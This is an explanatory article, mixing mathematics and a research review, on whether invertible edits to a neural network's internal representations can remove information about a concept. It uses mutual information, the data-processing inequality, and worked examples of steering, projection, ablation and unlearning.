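# Can an invertible transformation of a model's representations remove information?

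## Hiding and removing information in a model's representations

A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer computes a vector, or list of numbers, that later layers use. Researchers call this vector a representation, an activation or a hidden state. Representations often contain more information than the network's task requires. For example, one may be able to predict a job applicant's gender from the vector that a language model computes for the application, even though nobody trained the model to record gender. Engineers can edit the vector to try to remove such information. Some edits are invertible, which means that the original vector can be computed from the edited one. Whether an invertible edit can remove information, or only hide it from some readers, depends partly on mathematics and partly on who the readers are and what tools they use.

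### Representations, edits and probes

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, hold one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describes this vector as a shared channel. At each layer, the network's components read the vector, compute an update and add it to the vector. Information from an early layer can therefore remain in the vector many layers later, even if no later component uses it.

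An edit is a function that someone applies to these vectors. Write h for a representation. Steering, which developers use to push a model towards or away from a behaviour, adds a fixed vector v at a chosen strength α:

h → h + αv

Projection takes out a direction w:

h → h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

The subtracted term is the component of h along w, so the result has no component in that direction and is otherwise unchanged. Changing the network's weights can also edit a representation indirectly, by making the same input produce a different vector. Many unlearning methods, which try to make a trained model lose chosen knowledge or the influence of chosen data, work this way.

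An edit targets a variable called the concept, A, such as the gender of a text's author or whether a picture shows an airplane. It turns the original representation X into Z = f(X). *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) uses this form to describe a wide range of erasers (edits meant to remove a concept and keep the rest), from a product of projections to a trained neural network. The function f takes X but not A as input, so that the eraser also works on new examples for which nobody has recorded the concept.

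To find out whether a representation carries a concept, researchers train a probe, which is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts a label from a vector. They freeze the network, run labelled examples through it, and train the probe on the vectors from one layer. Then they measure its accuracy on new examples. The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) traces the practice to two 2015 studies that predicted grammatical and semantic properties of words from their vectors. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the linear probe to examine a network layer by layer, and found that classes are easier to separate linearly in deeper layers.

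High probe accuracy is more informative than low accuracy. It means the concept can be decoded from the vector, whereas low accuracy, as Barez and colleagues note, may mean either that the information is absent or that the probe is too simple to extract it. However, a very flexible probe can score well by fitting chance patterns in a small dataset. One check is to train the same probe on random labels and see how much worse it does. Even when a probe can decode a concept, the network may not use that concept in its later computation.

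### Maps that merge and maps that do not

Suppose a model can produce only four representations, each a pair of numbers. The first number is 1 if a woman wrote the text and 0 if a man did. The second is 1 if the text is formal and 0 if it isn't. The concept A is the author's gender. The table shows what three edits do.

| Original | A | Swap (0,1) and (1,1) | Set first number to 0 | Set second number to 0 |
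|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | (0,0) | (0,0) | (0,0) |
| (0,1) | 0 | (1,1) | (0,1) | (0,0) |
| (1,0) | 1 | (1,0) | (0,0) | (1,0) |
| (1,1) | 1 | (0,1) | (0,1) | (1,0) |

The swap sends four different points to four different points, so reading the table backwards recovers the originals. Here, "invertible" means injective, which means that the function never sends two different inputs to the same output. Steering is invertible too, because adding (3,0) moves all four points and subtracting (3,0) brings them back.

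The last two columns show many-to-one maps. Setting the first number to 0, which is a projection along the direction (1,0), sends both (0,0) and (1,0) to (0,0), so no one can tell from the output which of the two was the input.

A transformation loses no information if it is injective on the representations the model can produce, meaning that it never maps two of them to the same point. It can still merge points the model never produces. For example, squaring maps both 3 and −3 to 9, but if a layer's outputs are never negative, they can be recovered from their squares.

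### Counting information in bits

To say how much of a concept an edit has taken out, one needs a measure, and the usual one comes from information theory. The entropy of a variable is the uncertainty about its value:

H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

The sum is over the possible values a, each with probability p(a). If women wrote half of the texts and men wrote the other half, H(A) = −(½ × (−1) + ½ × (−1)) = 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If men wrote nine texts in ten, H(A) falls to about 0.47 bits, because guessing "a man" is usually right.

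Mutual information is the part of that uncertainty which disappears, on average, once an observer sees the representation:

I(A;X) = H(A) − H(A|X)

Here H(A|X) is the uncertainty about A that remains once X is known. Mutual information is zero exactly when A and X are independent, meaning that knowing one doesn't help in guessing the other.

Suppose the four points are equally likely. The original vector determines the author's gender, so H(A|X) = 0 and I(A;X) = 1 bit. After the swap, each output still corresponds to only one gender, so the mutual information is still 1 bit. After the first number is set to 0, each of the two remaining outputs is equally likely to come from a man or a woman. The output no longer helps an observer guess the gender, and the mutual information is 0.

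Setting the second number to 0 also merges points, but it merges men with men and women with women, so it destroys the bit about formality and keeps the whole bit about gender. An edit can remove only part of the information about gender. If it moves (1,0) onto (0,0) and leaves the other three points alone, the observer has to guess the gender half of the time and knows it the other half, so half a bit remains.

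### Hiding and removal

Mutual information does not measure how hard the information is to read. Before the swap, a probe needs only the first number to predict A. Afterwards, A is 0 when the two numbers agree and 1 when they differ. A probe that compares the two numbers still gets every text right, but no straight line separates the two groups. The men's and women's vectors have the same average, (½, ½), and a linear probe that minimises the standard logistic loss predicts 50:50 for every text.

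An edit hides information when the representation still holds it but some observers can no longer use it. Removal requires the mutual information I(A;Z) between the concept A and the edited representation Z to be zero, so that no observer can learn anything about A from Z by any method. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* uses the same condition to define perfect erasure, and distinguishes it from linear erasure, after which a nonlinear classifier may still retrieve the concept. Mutual information is hard to estimate from a finite sample, which is one reason experimenters often use probes instead.

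Training an image classifier to forget a class can hide information about that class without removing it. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) worked with a classifier that sorts small pictures from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. A deep network turns each picture into a vector of features, and a last layer computes a score for each class from that vector. To make the model forget one class, such as airplanes, they trained it further on pictures of that class with random labels. Accuracy on the forgotten class fell from 93.98% to 0.00%, which is complete success by the usual test. They then froze the features and trained a new linear classifier on them, using pictures from all ten classes. It recognised the forgotten class 92.49% of the time, compared with 94.02% for the same kind of classifier trained on the original model's features.

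The features of the forgotten class still clustered in their own region, but the last layer no longer mapped that region to the class's label. Changing the last layer is enough to produce this effect. When Gao and colleagues applied the random labels to that layer alone and left the features untouched, accuracy on the forgotten class was again 0.00%. The map applied to the representation was then the identity, Z = X, which is invertible and removes no information.

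In the same experiment, Gao and colleagues also trained a model from scratch without the class, and a probe on its features still recognised the class 77.35% of the time. Features that a network learns from nine classes of picture also help distinguish a tenth. A high probe score after unlearning therefore shows that the representation carries information about the concept, but it doesn't prove that traces of the deleted training pictures remain.

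In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) call it "output forgetting" when a model's answers match those of a model retrained without the data to be forgotten. They prove that even a perfect match in answers does not guarantee matching representations. Similarly, in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that brief fine-tuning often restores a language model's supposedly forgotten behaviour.

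### Who needs removal

Whether hiding information is enough depends on what others can access. If a company shows users only the classifier's answers, a model that never outputs "airplane" may be enough. But if the company publishes the weights or shares the vectors, anyone who has them can train a probe to recover the hidden information.

Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, lets people demand that an organisation erase their personal data. In February 2026 the EDPB, the board of European data protection regulators, called this one of the most frequently exercised rights in the law. The EDPB also reviewed how organisations comply. According to *Delete and Disclose*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, organisations that rely on anonymisation instead of deletion often apply only pseudonymisation or partial masking, which falls short of the legal standard.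 Pseudonymisation that replaces each name with a unique code is invertible for anyone who has the list of codes.

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that how Article 17 applies to a trained model is still in dispute. They distinguish between removing the effect of training data from a model and suppressing content in its outputs, two goals that people tend to confuse. No one can find and delete a record in a model's weights as they would in a database, so removal in their sense typically means training a new model without the data. This is narrower than removing a concept, because a model that was never trained on a picture of Spiderman might still produce something that resembles him, much as the nine-class network could distinguish a tenth class. Regulators seem aware of the difficulty. According to National Law Review's *Regulating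 the Irreversible* (2026), the EDPB's draft guidelines on web scraping acknowledge that what a model has learned cannot easily be unlearned at present.

An organisation may want to hide or remove sensitive attributes even when nobody has asked for data to be deleted. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* gives two examples. An organisation that screens résumés may want to keep a candidate's gender from affecting its decision, and a firm that sells representations may want to protect the gender or race of the people behind the data. The second task is harder because the customers have the vectors and can train any classifier on them.

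A developer may also want to remove hazardous knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon, from a model before releasing its weights. One approach is to filter the training data. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which O'Brien and colleagues trained three models of 6.9 billion parameters on differently filtered data and showed that filtering can remove knowledge that serves as a proxy for biohazardous capabilities. A developer with a finished model would have to train it again to use this approach, or else try to edit the knowledge out.

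### The short answer and its four conditions

An invertible edit to a model's representations removes no information, because an observer can undo the edit and read the original. For every concept A, the mutual information I(A;Z) with the edited representation Z equals I(A;X), the mutual information with the original representation X, regardless of a particular probe's results. This holds under four conditions.

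1. The edit is one map for all inputs. Suppose an eraser knows each author's gender, leaves the men's vectors alone and subtracts 1 from the first number of the women's. Each step is invertible by itself, yet the women's points land exactly on the men's and the bit is gone. Taken together, the two steps are many-to-one.
2. The observer knows the map. Suppose a secret coin toss decides whether the edit flips the first number, 0 to 1 and 1 to 0. Someone who sees one vector and does not know how the coin fell learns nothing about the author. If the same toss governs the whole dataset, though, a labelled example gives it away.
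3. The arithmetic is exact and free of noise. Dividing the first number by 10,000 is invertible on paper. Store the result to two decimal places, and 0 and 0.0001 both become 0.00.
4. The observer has unlimited computing power. Invertibility guarantees that an inverse exists, which is no help to someone who cannot compute it. Four points need only a small table to undo. Cryptography relies on functions that are quick to compute and that no publicly known method reverses in any realistic time.

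The rule alone doesn't tell us what happens in practice, because real models round their numbers and real observers have limited resources. The proof that the rule holds when all four conditions are met comes first below, followed by a separate test of each condition.

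## Why an invertible map preserves mutual information

The proof uses the data-processing inequality, a result from information theory that no computation on a vector can increase the information it carries about something else. If an invertible edit reduced a vector's information about a concept, undoing the edit would restore that information, which the inequality rules out.

### The data-processing inequality

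Suppose that someone computes T(X) from a representation X without looking at the concept A. The three variables then form a chain, in which T(X) depends on A only through X:

A → X → T(X)

For any such chain,

I(A;X) ≥ I(A;T(X))

Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, a set of lecture notes, proves this in three lines. With the letters used here, they are:

I(A;X) = H(A) − H(A|X)

= H(A) − H(A|X,T(X))

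≥ H(A) − H(A|T(X)) = I(A;T(X))

The first line is the definition of mutual information. The second holds because an observer who knows X can compute T(X), so also knowing T(X) changes nothing. In the third line, the observer knows only T(X). Losing X cannot reduce the observer's average uncertainty about A, so the term after the minus sign stays the same or grows.

An observation that reduces uncertainty on average can still increase it in a particular case, as an example in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* shows. When two fair coins are tossed, the probability that at least one shows heads is 3/4, so there are 0.81 bits of uncertainty about whether one does. Learning that the first coin shows tails raises the uncertainty to 1 bit, because the outcome then depends entirely on the second coin. But learning that the first coin shows heads leaves no uncertainty, so the average uncertainty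 after seeing the first coin is half a bit.

The inequality also covers edits that add random noise, provided the noise is independent of A given X. It does not cover an edit that uses A directly, such as the earlier one that shifted only the women's vectors. Such an edit could add information about the author's gender to a vector that had none.

### Applying the inequality twice

Now let T be invertible, with inverse T⁻¹. The inverse takes only T(X) as its input, so it adds one more link to the chain, and the inequality applies to that link too. The MIT notes write the two steps in one line:

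I(A;X) ≥ I(A;T(X)) ≥ I(A;T⁻¹(T(X))) = I(A;X)

The first step holds because the edit cannot add information about A, and the second because undoing the edit cannot add any either. The final equality holds because T⁻¹(T(X)) is just X. The line begins and ends with the same number, so the quantity in the middle must equal it as well:

I(A;T(X)) = I(A;X)

This argument doesn't depend on what A is, how often the model produces each representation, or whether T is linear or smooth. The result therefore holds for every concept, including those nobody has tested.

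Claude Shannon used the same argument for entropy in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). He considered a device that turns one sequence of symbols into another, followed by a second device that recovers the original. Neither device can increase entropy, and the final output is the same as the input, so the intermediate sequence must have the same entropy too.

Considering probes leads to a similar conclusion. If a probe predicts A from X, applying T⁻¹ to the edited vectors and then running the probe gives the same prediction for every text as before. The best achievable accuracy is therefore unchanged, though the combined probe may be far more complicated than the original.

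### A table with its columns rearranged

In the four-point example, the representation determined the author's gender completely. Suppose instead that it gives only a partial clue. It takes four values, and 16 equally likely texts fall into them like this:

| | X = 1 | X = 2 | X = 3 | X = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts by men | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Texts by women | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Men and women wrote eight texts each, so H(A) = 1 bit. An observer who sees X = 1 knows that the author is a man. At X = 2 the odds are even, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, and at X = 3 or X = 4 they are three to one, which leaves 0.811 bits. Each value has probability ¼, so

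H(A|X) = ¼ × (0 + 1 + 0.811 + 0.811) = 0.656 bits

I(A;X) = 1 − 0.656 = 0.344 bits

Now apply an invertible edit that sends 1 to 3, 2 to 1, 3 to 4 and 4 to 2:

| | Z = 1 | Z = 2 | Z = 3 | Z = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts by men | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Texts by women | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The columns are the same as before, in a different order. The sum becomes ¼ × (1 + 0.811 + 0 + 0.811), which is again 0.656 bits, so the mutual information is still 0.344 bits. The calculation doesn't use the number at the top of a column. An observer's best guess is right 75% of the time in both tables.

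Measures that do use those numbers can change a lot. In the first table, the representation averages 1.875 for men's texts and 3.125 for women's. In the second, both averages are 2.5, so the correlation between gender and the representation is zero. A researcher who checked only the correlation would conclude that the edit had removed the information about gender.

More sophisticated measures can also change under an invertible map. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures dependence by comparing how similar pairs of examples are on each of two variables. With a suitable similarity function, or kernel, it is zero exactly when the variables are independent, just as mutual information is. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) points out that its nonzero values depend on the kernel and on the geometry of the representation, whereas an invertible map leaves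 mutual information unchanged. For this reason, the paper's eraser tries to preserve information by training a decoder to reconstruct the original vector from the erased one and the concept, rather than by maximising HSIC.

### Continuous vectors

Mathematicians often treat a representation as a continuous variable with a probability density p(x). If the concept has only a few possible values, the proof above needs no change, because H(A) and H(A|X) measure uncertainty about the concept, not the vector. But one can also compute mutual information from uncertainty about the vector, and an invertible map can change that uncertainty.

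The continuous counterpart of entropy is differential entropy:

h(X) = −∫ p(x) log₂ p(x) dx

Differential entropy depends on the units of measurement. Recording a length in millimetres instead of metres increases its differential entropy by log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits, even though it gives no new information about the length.

For a smooth invertible map T, the change depends on the Jacobian matrix J(x), which contains the partial derivatives of T at x. The absolute value of its determinant, |det J(x)|, is the factor by which T stretches volume near x. Where T stretches the space, it spreads the same probability over a larger volume, so the density falls by that factor:

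p_Z(T(x)) = p_X(x) / |det J(x)|

Taking −log₂ of both sides and averaging over X gives

h(T(X)) = h(X) + E[log₂ |det J(X)|]

where E means the average. The same calculation works separately for the texts that share a value of A. Averaged over the values of A, it gives

h(T(X)|A) = h(X|A) + E[log₂ |det J(X)|]

The extra term is identical in both equations because T is the same map for every value of A. When both entropies are finite, mutual information is h(X) − h(X|A), so the extra term cancels. Shannon's paper explains that differences of entropies do not depend on the coordinate system, since both entropies change by the same amount.

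*Adaptation of olfactory receptor abundances for efficient coding* (2018) derives the invariance directly from probability densities. Mutual information is the average logarithm of a ratio of densities, and an invertible map introduces the same determinants in the numerator and denominator, so they cancel. *Category learning in deep neural networks* (2025) uses the invariance to test its approximate formula for the mutual information between a category and a network's input, and checks that the formula gives the same answer after any invertible change of coordinates.

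For example, suppose the concept is the author's age, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and one number in the representation equals this age plus independent noise, also with variance 1. Suppose also that the age and the noise both follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. A Gaussian variable with variance σ² has differential entropy ½ log₂(2πeσ²). The number in the representation has variance 2, or variance 1 once the age is known. Multiplying this number by ten multiplies both variances by 100 and adds log₂ 10, about 3.32 bits, to both entropies.

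| | Before | After multiplying by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| h(X), age unknown | 2.55 bits | 5.87 bits |
| h(X\|A), age known | 2.05 bits | 5.37 bits |
| Mutual information | 0.50 bits | 0.50 bits |

If we divided by ten instead, the differential entropy given the age would fall to −1.27 bits, but the mutual information would still be half a bit. An amount of stored information can't be negative, so a fall in differential entropy is not evidence that an edit has removed information. The equality holds only if no noise is added after the map.

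### Only the reachable representations matter

The proof applies T⁻¹ only to vectors that the edit has produced from real representations, so T need only be injective on those.

This matters for language models because their inputs are discrete. All possible texts can be listed, even if the list never ends, and a model without random noise computes one vector for each text at a given layer and position. *MUtE* (2026), a paper on concept erasure, notes that each text therefore corresponds to a point mass, meaning a single point with nonzero probability. The smooth densities of the previous examples only approximate this setting, while the proof based on the data-processing inequality applies exactly. Stretching the gaps between points does not change their probabilities, so the ordinary entropy H(X) also stays the same.

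Even a map to fewer dimensions can preserve all the information. In the four-point example, the map a + 2b turns each pair of numbers (a,b) into a single number. It is not invertible on the whole plane, because it sends both (2,0) and (0,1) to 2, but the model never produces (2,0). The four points it does produce go to 0, 1, 2 and 3, so anyone who knows the possible points can recover the originals.

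### When a many-to-one map preserves a concept

Setting the second number to 0 in the four-point example merged reachable points but kept the whole bit about gender. To see when this happens in general, give an observer both X and Z = T(X), and split the information into parts in two ways:

I(A;X,Z) = I(A;X) + I(A;Z|X)

I(A;X,Z) = I(A;Z) + I(A;X|Z)

A term such as I(A;X|Z) is the information about A that X adds for someone who already has Z. Since Z adds nothing for someone who has X, I(A;Z|X) is zero, and therefore

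I(A;X) − I(A;Z) = I(A;X|Z)

The right-hand side is the information that the edit has lost. *On the Upper Limit of Separability* (2017) derives the inequality this way for a concept with two classes and states that the loss is zero exactly when each class has the same probability given Z as given X. Statisticians then call Z a sufficient statistic for A. For example, an edit can merge two representations without losing information about gender if the author is equally likely to be a woman given either one.

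In the first table of 16 texts, X = 3 and X = 4 both give odds of three to one that the author is a woman. Merging them produces one column with two men's texts and six women's, so the odds are still three to one and the mutual information stays at 0.344 bits. The difference between 3 and 4 carried no information about whether the author was a man or a woman. Merging X = 1 with X = 2 instead lowers the mutual information to 0.189 bits, because X = 1 identifies the author as a man and X = 2 gives even odds.

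An exercise in Tulsiani's notes involves a much larger merge. Someone picks one of two coins with different biases and tosses it repeatedly, and an observer tries to work out which coin was picked. For either coin, two sequences with the same number of heads are equally likely, so the order of the tosses doesn't help identify the coin. For ten tosses, replacing the sequence with the number of heads reduces 1,024 possibilities to 11 and loses no information about which coin was picked.

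A many-to-one map can also preserve all the relevant information when the variables are continuous. The MIT notes compare a Gaussian distribution with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak. If both are symmetric around zero, a number's sign doesn't help identify which distribution it came from. Taking the absolute value therefore merges every number with its negative without losing any information about which distribution produced it.

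Invertibility is therefore sufficient to preserve information about a concept, but it isn't necessary. *Are Deep Neural Architectures Losing Information?* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2020) concludes that a network preserves all the information about its input if and only if it is invertible, but that result concerns the whole input rather than a single concept. If A is X itself, merging any two representations that both occur with positive probability loses information, because an observer can no longer tell which of them was the original.

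Liu and colleagues built an invertible network that cleans up noisy pictures, and they discuss how it can take out the noise if it preserves everything. They answer that it may map the noise to values too close to zero to see. In exact arithmetic, this hides the noise without removing it.

### Copies in other vectors

The theorem compares one representation with its edited version, but a transformer's vectors for other tokens and layers may carry the same concept. If an edit removes information about gender from one vector, the data-processing inequality guarantees that later computation on that vector alone cannot restore it. However, attention lets each token's vector take in information from other tokens' vectors, so a later layer may pick up gender again from an unedited vector.

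Leaving even one of those other vectors unedited may leave all of the information available. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that, under standard initialisation and training, transformers of the kind used for text generation almost surely give different prompts different hidden states. A hidden state that identifies the prompt also holds, in principle, whatever information the prompt contains about its author.

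Testing each vector separately can also miss information. After the swap in the four-point example, gender depends only on whether the two numbers agree. Suppose one token's vector stores the first number and another's stores the second. Each number alone is equally likely to be 0 or 1 for either gender, so each vector has zero mutual information with A, but together they carry the full bit. Showing that a model's internal state no longer contains a concept would therefore require treating all the vectors an observer can see as a single representation.

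## Which common edits can be undone

An invertible edit preserves all mutual information, so if an edit's formula shows that it is invertible, the edit can't remove a concept. The names developers give edits are a less reliable guide. Some edits called rotations are invertible while others merge points, and edits called "ablation" remove no information at most strengths. In the table, h is the original vector, z is the edited vector and v is a direction of length 1.

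| Edit | Formula for z | How to undo it, or what it merges |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a vector | h + αv | Subtract αv |
| Rotating by a fixed angle | Rh | Multiply by Rᵀ |
| Reflecting | h − 2(h·v)v | Reflect again |
| Partial ablation, α ≠ 1 | h − α(h·v)v | Add (α/(1−α))(z·v)v |
| Matching a mean and covariance (full rank) | A(h − μ) + ν | Compute A⁻¹(z − ν) + μ |
| Coupling layer, on the two halves (a, b) of h | (a, b·exp(s(a)) + t(a)) | Subtract t(a) from the second half, then multiply it by exp(−s(a)) |
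| Projecting out a direction | h − (h·v)v | Merges vectors that differ only along v |
| Replacing a component by its mean, m | h − (h·v)v + mv | Merges the same vectors as projection |
| Clamping a component to a constant, c | h − (h·v)v + cv | Merges the same vectors as projection |
| Rotating to a fixed angle | (part of h outside the plane) + (length of the part inside) × w, for a fixed w in the plane | Merges vectors that differ only in their angle within the plane |
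| ReLU | max(0, x) for each number x in h | Merges all negative values with zero |

The last five edits merge points somewhere in the space of all vectors, though not necessarily points that the model can produce.

### Edits with an inverse

Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, rotate a model's vectors within a plane. They choose two perpendicular directions of length 1, b₁ and b₂, turn the part of the vector that lies in their plane by an angle φ, and leave the rest alone:

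R = I − (b₁b₁ᵀ + b₂b₂ᵀ) + [b₁ b₂] R_φ [b₁ b₂]ᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix and R_φ is the 2×2 rotation matrix. Rotating by −φ undoes the edit. Dang and Ngo (2026) prove in *Selective Steering* that this rotation preserves the length of every vector.

The same construction works in more than two dimensions. Bunin, Bylinkin and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering*, use the matrix

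M = I + B(Q − I)Bᵀ

The columns of B are perpendicular vectors of length 1, and Q rotates vectors within the subspace they span. The inverse of M is its transpose, Mᵀ. When Q = −I, the formula becomes I − 2BBᵀ, which flips the sign of every component in the subspace, so applying it twice restores the original vector. If B has one column, this is the reflection in the table.

Affine matching shifts and stretches one set of vectors until it has the same mean and covariance as another. *SAKE* (2025), a method for changing what a language model answers about a fact, applies such a map to the last hidden state of a prompt's final token. In one dimension, for example, subtracting 3, multiplying by 3 and adding 10 turns data with mean 3 and standard deviation 2 into data with mean 10 and standard deviation 6. Subtracting 10, dividing by 3 and adding 3 recovers the original data. With vectors, a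 matrix A does the stretching, and it has an inverse if both covariance matrices have full rank, meaning that both sets of data vary in every direction. If the target data do not vary in some direction, A flattens that direction and maps different points to the same point. This can easily happen, because a covariance matrix estimated from fewer examples than the vector has dimensions never has full rank.

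A coupling layer can be a complicated nonlinear transformation and still be invertible. It leaves one half of the vector, a, unchanged, and scales and shifts the other half, b, using functions s(a) and t(a). *Generative Models* (2026) points out that s and t need not be invertible. Suppose s(a) = 0, so that b is only shifted, and t(a) = a². The layer then sends (2,5) to (2,9) and (−2,5) to (−2,9). Squaring loses the sign of a, but a itself is still in the output, so an observer can recompute a² = 4 and subtract it from 9 to recover b = 5.

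The swap in the four-point example worked similarly, keeping the second number the same and using it to determine whether to flip the first. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) uses coupling layers on sentence representations from a language model, and *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) applies reversible networks, a related design, to hidden states.

Some recent steering methods move a vector along a continuous path instead of in one jump. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) trains a network to compute a velocity at each point, then follows the differential equation dh/dt = velocity(h, t, c) for a fixed time, where c describes the desired concept. If the velocity varies smoothly enough, two paths never meet, so running time backwards recovers the starting point. However, a computer follows the path in steps, and steps that are too long can merge points. The exact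 solution of dx/dt = −x shrinks x without ever merging two points. If each step adds the velocity times the step length, one step of length 1 sends every x to x − x = 0, but a step of length 0.1 multiplies x by 0.9, which is invertible. ODESteer, described in *Steering Geometry* (2026), uses a fixed step size, so whether its edit can be undone may depend on that size.

### Edits that merge points

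Projection maps all the vectors on each line parallel to v to a single vector. LEACE erases a concept with a projection chosen so that no linear probe can predict the concept, and this projection merges vectors in the same way.

Replacing the component by a mean gives the formula

h → h − (h·v − m)v

*Centered Ablation* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) compares this edit with plain projection, taking m from the average vector of one class of prompts. The edited vector may be more like those that later layers normally receive. However, it differs from the projected vector only by mv, which is the same for every input, so both edits remove the same information, as does clamping to any other constant.

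Developers can also build the projection into the weights. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) gives the formula W′ = W − vvᵀW for each weight matrix W whose output is added to the model's shared channel. The outputs of the edited matrices have no component along v, so the effect is the same as projecting the vectors while the model runs.

Later layers can write to a direction again after it is projected out, so *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) projected out one direction at all 80 layers of a model. The direction was associated with answers that derail. Derailed answers fell from 21 to 9 out of 50 on one half of the test items and from 23 to 5 out of 50 on the other. Some answers still derailed even though every layer received vectors with no component along the direction.

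Rotation merges points when the developer fixes the final angle instead of the amount of turning. Vu and Nguyen use this version too, to bring every vector to the angle at which a behaviour is strongest. Suppose the target is 90° and two vectors have components (3,4) and (5,0) in the plane. Both components have length 5, so both become (0,5). If the vectors were otherwise identical, they are now indistinguishable, even though the edit preserved their lengths.

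Small changes to plain steering can have the same effect. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, compare six ways of pushing a vector towards a direction v. The first adds αv with the same α for every input, which is invertible. Others behave differently:

- One method chooses α separately for each vector, so that every result makes the same angle with v. The result then depends only on the part of h that is perpendicular to v, so the edit merges the same vectors as projection.
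- Another adds a fixed αv and then rescales the result to the original length. In one dimension with α = 5, the number 3 becomes 8 and then 3 again, while −3 becomes 2 and then 3. The two merge. If α is smaller than the length of every vector the model produces, the edit is invertible.
- A third reduces the angle to v by a fixed amount, but never below zero. With a reduction of 30°, angles of 10° and 20° both become 0°, while 50° becomes 20° and is recoverable.

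ReLU, an ordinary step in many networks, can also serve as an edit. It keeps 3 as 3 but turns both −3 and −1 into 0, so its output alone can't be used to recover a negative input. A layer that computes both ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) loses nothing, since subtracting the second from the first gives x.

### Partial ablation

Ablation usually means projecting out a component completely, but a developer can also subtract only a share α of it:

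T = I − αvvᵀ

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, used α = 0.5, 1 and 1.5 on small transformers trained on nested brackets. The edit multiplies the component along v by 1 − α and leaves the rest of the vector alone. To undo it, divide that component by 1 − α, which is possible unless α = 1. The inverse matrix is

T⁻¹ = I + (α/(1−α))vvᵀ

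To check this, write β for the unknown coefficient in the inverse and multiply. Because v has length 1, vᵀv = 1, and so

(I − αvvᵀ)(I + βvvᵀ) = I + (β − α − αβ)vvᵀ

The last term is zero when β(1 − α) = α, so β = α/(1 − α). The same formula works for several directions at once if we replace vvᵀ with P, the projection matrix onto the subspace they span.

Suppose that two classes are equally common and that the component along v has a mean of −2 in one and +2 in the other, with a Gaussian spread of standard deviation 1 in each. Suppose also that the rest of the vector is unrelated to the class and to this component. The best rule is to guess the class from the sign of the component. It fails only when a value lies more than two standard deviations from its class's mean, in the direction of the other class, so it is right 97.7% of the time. The table shows what happens after partial ablation.

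| α | Class means | Standard deviation | Best accuracy | To undo, multiply the component by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 and +2 | 1 | 97.7% | 1 |
| 0.5 | −1 and +1 | 0.5 | 97.7% | 2 |
| 0.9 | −0.2 and +0.2 | 0.1 | 97.7% | 10 |
| 0.99 | −0.02 and +0.02 | 0.01 | 97.7% | 100 |
| 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 50% | No inverse |
| 1.5 | +1 and −1 | 0.5 | 97.7% | −2 |

The edit shrinks the gap between the classes and the spread within them by the same factor, so the classes overlap exactly as much as before. Accuracy therefore stays at 97.7% as α approaches 1, then drops to 50% at α = 1, where every vector has the same component. This sharp drop depends on exact arithmetic, since noise added after the edit would blur a small gap more than a large one.

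At α = 1.5, the classes swap sides. A probe trained before the edit is right 2.3% of the time, but one trained afterward is right 97.7% of the time. At α = 2, the edit is the reflection from the first table.

### Edits whose strength depends on the input

A developer may want to erase a component from some vectors and spare the others. A gate, g(h), computes a number between 0 and 1 from the vector itself, and the edit subtracts that share of the component:

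h → h − g(h)Ph

*SCOPE* (Cai, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a gate of this kind to make a classifier forget whole classes. The gate compares the classifier's highest score among the classes to forget with its highest score among the other classes. It opens gradually as the difference grows, while a hard version switches from 0 to 1.

A gated edit is still one map for all inputs, because it uses only h and not the true label. If g were the same for every vector and less than 1, this would be partial ablation and would have an inverse. Letting g vary can fold the space. Take a single number h, so that Ph = h, and let the gate rise steadily from 0 at h = 0 to 1 at h = 4, so that g(h) = h/4 in between:

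h → h(1 − h/4)

A gate that removes a fraction g(h) of each value h leaves h(1 − g(h)). With g(h) = h/4, the number 1 loses a quarter and the number 3 loses three quarters, so both become 0.75. As h increases from 0 to 4, the output rises to 1 at h = 2 and then falls back to 0, so each output between 0 and 1 comes from two different inputs. The smooth logistic gate 1/(1 + e^(−h)) also merges inputs, sending both 1 and about 1.6 to 0.27. The gentler gate g(h) = h/10 merges no two points on the same range, because the output keeps rising from 0 to 2.4.

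In higher dimensions, the edit is invertible if the gate g stays below 1 and depends only on the part of the vector outside P's subspace. The edit leaves that part unchanged, so an observer can compute g again from it and divide the part inside the subspace by 1 − g, as with a coupling layer.

Some gated edits merge points even though both maps they switch between are invertible. *Householder Pseudo-Rotation* (2024) reflects undesired vectors across a plane to the desired side, then adjusts them further. In the two-class example, the reflection alone leaves positive components unchanged and reverses the sign of negative ones, so −2 and 2 both become 2. Because the two classes started as mirror images, they now have identical distributions, and the best possible accuracy is 50%. The reflection preserves every vector's length but removes the class information, which partial ablation at α =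 0.9 kept despite shrinking the component tenfold.

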